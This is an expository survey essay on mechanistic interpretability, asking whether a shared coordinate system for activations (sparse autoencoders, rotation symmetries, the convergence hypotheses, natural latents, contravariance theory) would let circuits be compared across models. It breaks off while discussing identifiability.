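# Whether a universal coordinate system for internal states would allow circuits to be compared across model architectures

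## Features, circuits and the lack of common axes between models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, which are the parts of a network, and the connections between them, that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers find circuits one model at a time. One of the best-known is described as a list of numbered parts of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Parts with the same numbers in another model may do something entirely different, so researchers have to start again to find out whether a newer model produces the same behaviour in the same way.

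One proposed remedy is a universal coordinate system for internal states, a fixed set of named axes in which researchers could write the internal states of any model. They would describe a circuit once in terms of these axes and then look it up in other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope as a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult when interpreting a new model. It also notes that if circuits differ completely from model to model, it makes little sense to spend a lot of manual labour on the details of any one circuit. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* presents a concrete attempt at such a system, a single list of concepts learned from several networks at once.

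### Internal states and the parts that produce them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, and this list is the internal state (or activation). In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 numbers.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps one running list per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer turns the state h into a new state in two steps:

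h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The state at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for every token it can draw on. It weights each of those tokens by how well its key matches the query, then adds up the tokens' "values" using those weights. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and so bring information about that name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

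The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step works on each token separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Some neurons have an obvious role. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

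Most neurons are hard to interpret because, on the standard account, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, usually as directions in the space of its internal states. The strength of a feature in a given state is the state's projection onto the feature's direction. For example, if "the text is in French" had the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a model with two-number states, the state (3, 1) would hold that feature at strength 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 = 2.6. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

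Researchers find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned list, called the dictionary. For a state x, it computes a strength fᵢ ≥ 0 for every entry and rebuilds the state as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the dᵢ are the feature directions. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of 24,576 entries for states of 768 numbers, and one of the entries responds to the phrase "more or less".

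### Circuits and how researchers test them

The John-and-Mary prompt comes from the task behind the GPT-2 circuit. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small produces this answer with 26 of its 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. As *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises the two best-known classes, "name-mover" heads produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one, the repeated "John". The model gets roughly 80% of such prompts right.

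A simpler circuit, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. When B appears again, a later head, the induction head, uses that information to find C.

Researchers test such claims mainly with activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. They run the model on one prompt, replace the state of one part with the state the same part had on another prompt, and measure how the output changes. For the example above, the second prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If swapping in one head's output from that run weakens the model's preference for "Mary", the head contributes to the behaviour. If the preference doesn't change, the head probably doesn't contribute, though another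 part may have compensated for the swap.

Faithfulness measures the share of the model's performance that the circuit as a whole preserves when states from other inputs replace everything outside it. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the faithfulness is 75%. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the behaviour, so even within one model a circuit is usually an incomplete account.

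### Why the numbers do not correspond

Suppose again that a model's state has only two numbers, and that on some input it is (3, 1). A later part of the model computes a score from the state using the weights (2, 1), which gives 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. Rotating every state a quarter turn anticlockwise turns (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). With the old weights, the score would drop to 2×(−1) + 1×3 = 1, but rotating the weights too, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), brings it back to (−1)×(−1) + 2×3 = 7.

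The rotated model gives the same output as the original on every input, but the first number in its state is −1 where the original's is 3, so "the first number" has no common meaning across the two models. The features are preserved. The French direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and its strength in the rotated state is still 2.6. Rotation changes only the coordinates and preserves lengths and angles, which is why translation between models is worth attempting.

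The same method works in full-size models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let Q be a rotation, Qᵀ its inverse, and x the state. A layer that reads the state with a matrix W_in now reads the rotated state Qx with the adjusted matrix W_in Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, (W_in Qᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x, and the nonlinear step receives the same input as before. The layer's output matrix W_out becomes Q W_out, which rotates what the layer adds to the stream to match.

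*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that rotating the states throughout a transformer leaves its output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. The first matrix, which turns tokens into states, applies the rotation, and the last matrix undoes it. The proof requires that the normalisation between layers only divides the state by its length, which rotation doesn't change. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the numbers in the state, and rotation can change that average. For example, rotating (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), and the average drops from 2 to 1. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the output unchanged. They then choose axes that let them remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance.

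In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters, and its test loss, about 3.02, barely changed.

### Which parts can rotate

Rotating the axes is harmless only where no operation acts on each number separately. The nonlinear function inside an MLP layer does act on each number separately, so rotation can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated to (1, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The nonlinearity therefore largely fixes the axes. According to the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, the neurons can still be reordered and, for functions like ReLU, rescaled. Where one linear layer directly follows another, any reversible change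 of axes is harmless, including stretching.

Attention heads fall in between. In a modern transformer, according to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the values inside a head can rotate freely, but the queries and keys can rotate only within separate two-dimensional planes, because the usual method of marking word order already rotates them in those planes.

The vocabulary fixes the axes at a model's input and output. Output number 500, for example, is the score of the same token in every model with the same vocabulary. The vocabulary does not fix the axes of the internal states, because the matrices that translate between tokens and states are trained with the rest of the model and can absorb a rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that a rotation has an effect only where it meets something that cannot absorb it, such as an output matrix that researchers have frozen. Models that share such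 matrices do have some directions in common, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) bases its account of differently seeded models on the contrast between these directions and the interior ones.

In practice, the residual stream can be rotated a little less freely than the bare argument suggests, because most normalisation layers also multiply each number by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that in models with the common RMSNorm layer, unless one folds these gains into the weights, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the model's function are reorderings and sign flips. Two models that compute the same function can still have different coordinates. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model is minus coordinate 203 of the other.

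Trained models show some preference for their own axes. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which should not happen if features point in arbitrary directions. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of every weight separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) found further evidence for this explanation by training copies of a transformer that began as the same function with different axes inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices were 56% apart.

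Singh also shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. Even if two training runs both align their features with the axes, the same feature can be on a different axis in each run, so this alignment does not give the models common axes.

The numbering of components larger than single coordinates doesn't match across models either. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share the same design and data. Dictionaries don't solve this by themselves, because researchers train each SAE on one model, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) observes that two models' dictionaries have no built-in correspondence. The "more or less" entry mentioned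 above is number 2,982 at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small transformer, while its counterpart in Mamba-130M, a model of a different design, is number 609 at layer 12. Researchers have to find this match by comparing when the two entries are active.

### What "the same" can mean

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a mechanism can be universal, that is, common to different models:

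- Functional: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic: they get there by the same steps. Do transformers trained to sort strings always learn the same sorting algorithm?
- Representational: their states contain the same information, for instance the position of each token in the text.
- Implementation: individual parts do the same specialised job, as induction heads do in many models.

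All four are matters of degree, and models can easily match on one without matching on another. Two networks can sort equally well by different methods. The original and rotated models above agree in function, steps and information, and differ only in what each separate number does. Proposing a shared index is primarily a claim about representation, while anyone comparing circuits wants to know about steps.

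Trott lists five ways two circuits might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they interact with other parts, and what region of the weights or states they occupy. Trott also followed heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, using nine seeds (random starting points for training) for each size. These heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their location varied much more.

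How much the models differ also matters. The smallest difference is a different random seed. Models that differ only in seed have the same number of layers and states of the same length, so a rotation could conceivably map one model's states onto the other's. Gurnee and colleagues studied such models to get a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect across larger changes.

Transformers of different sizes or families have activation vectors of different lengths, and no rotation can turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 1,280. Researchers also have to decide which layers to compare. The models may differ in vocabulary and training data too.

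The widest gap is between models with different architectures. Mamba is a state space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size running state instead of using attention. One Mamba block combines the roles of a transformer's attention and MLP layers, and *Towards Universality* notes that Mamba has almost no counterpart to MLP neurons. The paper also points out that the gaps are nested, because changing the architecture always changes the initialization and the course of training too.

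### The proposal as a chain of conditions

For a shared index to carry a circuit from one model to another, five things have to hold.

1. The states agree: both models represent much the same properties of their inputs, in similar relations to one another.
2. The states can be translated: some map, learnable from examples, takes the states of each model into the index without losing what the circuit uses.
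3. The index entries are stable: building the index again gives the same entries. Otherwise a name in it refers to nothing fixed.
4. Matched entries bring matched connections: if one entry drives another in the first model, their counterparts are connected in the same way in the second.
5. All this survives a change of architecture.

Comparing circuits requires matching the connections between entries as well as the entries themselves. Two models might both have an entry for "John is the repeated name" and one for "the answer is Mary", but one could reach the answer by suppressing John and the other by boosting Mary. Research has concentrated on the earlier conditions. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues observe in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* that comparisons between models have so far mostly worked on a single layer, and on representations rather than circuits. The full proposal needs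 every condition, but a more modest index, such as one covering different seeds of the same transformer, could do without the last.

There are three views on the proposal. The first is that models trained on similar tasks converge on much the same internal states whatever their design, so a shared index exists. The second is that states may match, but different connections can produce and use the same states, so matching the states would not match the circuits. The third is that researchers can compare circuits without a shared index, by intervening in each model and comparing the effects. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes a related case for using causal methods in any comparison of networks.

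## The view that models converge on the same internal states

This view took shape in research on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third, called universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues offered as evidence for convergence two kinds of neuron that they found in four image classifiers of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers also traced the circuit behind the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation excite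 them, and those with an opposing orientation inhibit them.

They did not show that the other networks build their curve detectors in the same way, and they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. To prove it, they wrote, researchers would first have to show that different models learn the same features and not just correlated ones, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would be active on many of the same images. Researchers would then have to find matching features over several layers of several models and show that the weights between them have the same structure. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", a phrase that Gurnee and colleagues later adapted for circuits. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models.

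### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues more broadly that the whole internal states of networks with different architectures, training objectives and even types of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They get closer to it, the paper argues, as the networks grow and improve. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are both shadows of the same world.

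Huh and colleagues compare models without common axes by looking at how each model arranges its inputs relative to one another. They take the inner product of the states for every pair of inputs, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. Rotating the states does not change these inner products, and the two models' states can have different numbers of dimensions. For each input, they then find the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the fraction that both models share. If k is 10 and two models share 4 of a photo's neighbours, that photo scores 0.4. The alignment score is the average over all inputs.

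They applied this measure to 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks were more aligned with one another than models that did badly. Huh and colleagues compare this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, since the strong models resemble one another and the weak ones are weak in different ways.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received the images, the language model received the captions, and the score measured how much the two models agreed on which items were neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it aligned with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

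"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks than a model that does one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, whereas two small models may arrive at different approximations of it. Finally, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large models from using their extra capacity to represent the same things in needlessly complicated ways.

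They back this up with a mathematical model of an idealised world, a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, its states satisfy

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. Since images and descriptions correspond one to one, two images occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on images and a network trained on descriptions therefore end up with the same inner products, up to a constant.

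Convergence on the same internal states would greatly help a shared index. Suppose two models' states have the same number of dimensions, and the same inner products once each model's average state is subtracted. Then some rotation or reflection turns one set of centered states into the other. Researchers would still have to decide which axes to name.

A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information that the inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models align. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the alignment between language and vision models.

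The convergence hypothesis has been influential. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites common representations across models as part of its evidence that such a theory is emerging. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) disputes the measurements behind the hypothesis, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports higher similarity between untrained language models than between trained ones.

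*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similarity measures cannot determine what a state represents. Suppose a feature is active for dogs and occasionally for foxes at dusk. It might represent "dog", with some errors, or "dog or fox at dusk", and the correlations are the same either way. In an index with named entries, two models could therefore match closely on an entry that has the wrong name.

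### Natural latents

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers who accept that models converge still don't agree on what they converge to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a candidate. They start from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They then ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's.

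In their setup, Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to every combination of them. Each explains the relation between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ, a quantity that they infer rather than observe. Two properties of Λ matter:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that connects the two.
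- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it has both properties. Their main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either state is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, one state reveals almost nothing more about the other, which gives mediation.

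The translatability theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this in the exact case, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix any value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, because Bob's latent mediates between them. Alice can compute her latent from either one, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), so these two values are always equal. They are also independent, so they must be constant. Alice's latent therefore takes only one value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's.

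For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. Alice's guarantee then requires that her latent can be computed from X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be computable from X₂ alone. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

In the gas example, Bob might think in terms of the average energy per molecule, or keep a full list of the molecules' positions and velocities in one chunk. Alice's latent, the temperature, can be calculated from either. If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation works in both directions.

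The theorem also applies when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

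The assumptions are more restrictive than the examples suggest, and a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that quantity is known. The heights of parents and their children are related, for example, but one can't calculate the same informative quantity with certainty from each of them alone.

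This limits what the theorem implies for circuits. Each half of a long French document reveals its language, so any latent that fully accounts for what the halves have in common must determine the language. But in the John-and-Mary prompt, the first clause doesn't reveal which name will be repeated, and the second doesn't reveal who else was there. "John is the repeated name" is therefore not redundant across the two clauses, although circuits use this kind of intermediate result.

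The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into the two observations and on the probabilities of those observations. They don't have to agree about everything else, but a strong and a weak language model will often give different probabilities for the same text. Researchers would also have to show that a network's internal state is a latent that mediates between two observations.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple enough for a usable index. Working out the language of a text from Bob's state might take a long calculation, in which case no direction in the state would correspond to "the text is in French".

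### Contravariance theory

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove results about simple translations between networks that solve the same task. The name refers to the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will be more alike. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks relies on the same idea.

In the basic version, each layer computes a list of numbers z = Wh + b from the previous layer's output h, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each number. Yamins and Nayebi define two kinds of alignment between networks A and B. Under weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns A's list into B's on every input, without losing information. Under strong alignment, the neurons in A and B pair off one to one, and the values in each pair differ only by a constant scale factor. For example, the value of neuron 5 in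 A before the ReLU might always be three times that of neuron 80 in B.

Weak alignment allows any amount of mixing between neurons. But the first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every "used" axis in the earlier layer is strongly aligned. With ReLU, an axis is used if its value is positive on some inputs and negative on others, the next layer gives it a nonzero weight, and its boundary between positive and negative values is separate from those of the other axes.

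The proof relies on the bend in ReLU at zero. Suppose a layer of A has two axes, and its output bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If B's axes are A's turned by 45 degrees, B's output bends along the diagonals. A linear map can stretch and tilt the outputs but can't move a bend, so no linear map relates the two networks at the next layer. The networks can be weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU only if their bends are in the same places, which fixes the axes up to scale.

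How many axes match depends on how hard the task is. Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given design can bring its loss down to ε, and let d be the number of axes in the layer. If A achieves this loss, the share of its axes with a match in B satisfies

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε) / d

If a layer has 3,072 neurons and the task needs at least 2,304 of them, then at least 75% of the layer's neurons have a counterpart in the other network. If the task needs only 307, the guarantee falls to about 10%, and the rest may or may not match.

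A second theorem removes the need to assume weak alignment at every layer. If two networks are aligned at the last layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that none of their units is redundant, then their earlier layers are aligned too. Both networks compute the same output from their last set of bends, so those bends must match. This aligns the layer before, and the same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, and they prove that exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

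A version of the result also covers networks that are only approximately aligned at the end, but its guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. Each layer multiplies the squared error by the square of a constant that depends on the network. If that constant were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the initial error was tiny. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for standard architectures.

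### What the theorems cover in transformers

Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to transformers. They conclude that the MLP neurons a model uses match individually across models, as in simpler networks, and that attention heads match as whole heads, by where they attend and what they output. The values inside a head need not match, because its internal axes are partly arbitrary.

The residual stream is only weakly aligned, as the rotation argument would suggest. A shared index would therefore need a learned translation for the residual stream, while MLP neurons and heads could in principle be matched one by one. Yamins and Nayebi argue that Kapoor and colleagues found little sign of shared axes in vision transformers because they looked for them in the residual stream.

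The result for attention also assumes that each head does something no other head in its network does, and that a single head in the other model reproduces all of it. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small gives some reason to doubt these assumptions, because several of its heads have similar jobs, and another model might easily divide those jobs differently.

Normalisation causes a further problem. Yamins and Nayebi construct two residual layers whose outputs agree exactly even though no linear map relates their inputs, because LayerNorm hides the difference. They argue that such cases are rare unless the architecture forces them. The MLP results for transformers cover the activation functions ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU instead, but Yamins and Nayebi expect the main ideas to carry over.

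The most important question is whether large models are close to minimal. Having far more parameters than necessary doesn't by itself weaken the bound, because m(ε) is compared with the width of a layer, not the number of parameters. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m(ε)/d is often moderate or high. They point out that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity.

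That argument is suggestive at best. Steady improvement shows that some of the added neurons help, but the bound counts only those that no network of the same design could do without. Ashkboos and colleagues shrank Llama-2 70B with little loss in performance, which suggests that the model was at least somewhat larger than it needed to be. Researchers could estimate m(ε) by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks, as Yamins and Nayebi propose. Until someone does, it is unknown whether the theorem implies that most neurons in a large language model should match or only a few.

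Training might also favour the exceptional networks. The proof shows that they are rare among all possible settings of the weights, but training doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to expect this problem, but they leave the question open.

Spare capacity can also lower some similarity scores. Suppose two networks have the same axes, but one has five copies of a particular axis. A linear map can discount the copies, but a measure based on inner products counts all five, so it can give the networks a low score even though their axes match. The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used should have the same weakness, so their score of 0.16 may understate the agreement between vision and language models.

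Contravariance theory makes a stronger claim than the Platonic hypothesis but covers fewer cases. It predicts that networks that solve the same task will align closely, whereas Huh and colleagues expect some alignment even between models trained on different tasks. The theorems allow two networks to differ in depth and width if their layers can be paired up, but they do not match the attention heads of a transformer with the running state of a model like Mamba.

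### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

An Umwelt is the world as an organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) accept that many models have similar internal states but reject the idea that they are approaching a single best representation. They argue that every system represents what its constraints make useful, and that two systems are alike to the extent that their constraints overlap. For a neural network, these constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

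The two accounts disagree most about why models' representations still differ. If there is one best representation, the differences should be errors that shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many of them to be systematic and useful. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different features of an image, but neither has a worse model of the world. Some features may still be universal, such as the presence of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal.

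The convergence that researchers have measured may arise because they have sampled a small, human-centred part of the range of possible models. Nearly all the vision models in these studies learned from photographs that people took, often with categories that people named, and most are either convolutional networks or transformers. Bosch and colleagues propose testing this explanation with more varied architectures, data and objectives.

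Much of their evidence comes from animals, whose senses and needs differ far more than the inputs and objectives of two language models trained on similar text. Their evidence from networks is more relevant. For instance, most conventionally trained vision models rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. They also cite differences between networks that started from different random weights, but these are hard to explain on their own account, because such networks can have identical architectures, data and objectives.

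Convergence theorists can reply that Huh and colleagues already limit their claim to general-purpose systems with rich inputs and enough capacity, and accept that specialised systems may find their own shortcuts. Bees and humans receive different information, which limits how closely their representations can align and would explain why they differ. On this view, the Umwelt hypothesis describes systems that are still far from the limit at which representations would converge.

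Bosch and colleagues anticipate part of this. They doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would develop human representations. They also predict that a huge model containing every Umwelt at once would need some way to select the relevant part, so only portions of it would resemble any individual system.

If convergence theorists can attribute every lasting difference between models to too little information or capacity, no observation would count against their view. A fair test would train models on the same rich data, vary the architecture or objective, and check whether the differences shrink as the models grow. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that they will, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that some will remain.

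Both accounts predict a lot of overlap between transformers trained on similar text, so a shared index for these models doesn't depend on which account is right. An index that covers different architectures might, because if architecture is one of the constraints on what a model represents, a whole class of models could lack some of the states in the index, however large the models become.

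## The view that matching states would still leave circuits unmatched

A fair way to test the claim that matching states would leave circuits unmatched is to assume a perfect index that translates every state of one model into the corresponding state of the other, and work out what would follow.

### What matched states imply

Suppose a layer in model A turns the state h into f(h), and a layer in model B turns the state k into g(k). Let E₁ map A's states to B's before these layers, and let E₂ map A's states to B's after them. With a shared index, each map would go from A's states to the index and then to B's states.

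On any real input, B's state before the layer is E₁(h), because the states match at that point. B's layer turns it into g(E₁(h)). The states also match after the layer, so B's new state has to be the translation of A's new state, which is E₂(f(h)). Therefore

g(E₁(h)) = E₂(f(h))

for every state h that a real input produces. Suppose A's layer doubles its input, and B holds each number at ten times A's scale before the layer and at the same scale after it. If A goes from 3 to 6, B goes from 30 to 6, so B's layer has to divide by 5. Up to the two maps, the layers compute the same function on these states.

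If the index works at every layer, researchers who know what each layer of A does can use it to predict what each layer of B will do on ordinary inputs.

However, the maps have to be simple for a match to mean anything, because a sufficiently complicated E₂ could perform the layer's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if all reversible maps are allowed. It also reports maps that perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that models encode the relevant information linearly.

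### States that no input produces

The equation covers only the states that real inputs produce. Suppose two models both hold the numbers x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every real input. One model computes y = 2x₁ and the other computes y = x₁ + x₂. When x₁ = x₂ = 3, both give 6, and their states match exactly before and after the layer.

If a researcher patches x₁ to 5 and leaves x₂ at 3, the first model gives 10 and the second gives 8. If the researcher patches only x₂ to 5, the first model still gives 6 and the second gives 8, so x₂ belongs only to the second model's circuit.

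In this example, the real states all lie on the line x₁ = x₂, so the equation doesn't determine how each layer responds to a difference between the two numbers. If the real states extended in every direction, they would determine a linear layer completely. Nonlinear layers could still differ wherever there are no real states.

States that a model doesn't enter in normal use still matter, because researchers find circuits by patching, which often creates such states. Replacing one attention head's output with its output from another prompt combines parts of two runs that may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural states but become active under an intervention and affect the output. New kinds of input can also produce such states without any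 patching. If x₁ and x₂ stop being equal, the two models will start to give different answers.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, make this argument more generally in the post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that methods that examine only the states tend to find "features of the activations" and not the features that the model computes with. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn a dictionary of four entries, one for each kind of object, because then only one has to be active at a time. A second model could have the same states but treat the four kinds of object as four unrelated cases. The two models' dictionaries would match perfectly, but the connections leading out of the entries would be quite different.

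### The division of labour within a layer

Two layers can match on every possible state and still divide the computation differently among their neurons. Suppose A's layer has one neuron, which applies ReLU to x and passes the result on with weight 2. B's layer has two neurons, which each apply ReLU to x and pass the result on with weight 1. When x is 3, A gives 2×3 = 6 and B gives 3 + 3 = 6. Their outputs are also equal for every other x, including any value a researcher patches in.

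But removing one neuron reduces A's output to 0 and B's only to 3. A's circuit has one neuron and B's has two, each of which does only part of what A's neuron does.

Extending the index to the neurons doesn't solve this. A's neuron then has the state 3 and B's neurons have the state (3, 3), and a linear map can relate the two. Removing one of B's neurons gives (3, 0), a state that no input produces, so the index again doesn't cover the difference. Contravariance theory excludes such duplicate neurons by assuming that networks are minimal, which trained models may not be.

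### Rival explanations of a single network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation of a trained network's behaviour. They call this property identifiability, after a similar concept in statistics. They used networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. They looked for rival explanations of one network at a time, and a network's states match themselves perfectly, so mismatched states cannot have caused their results.

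Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation specifies where in the network the computation happens and what each part computes, in this case as logic gates such as AND and OR. Researchers can answer either question first. Méloux and colleagues tried both orders, and both times they found more than one answer to each question.

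They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network alone and keeping those that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 different circuits in this one network.

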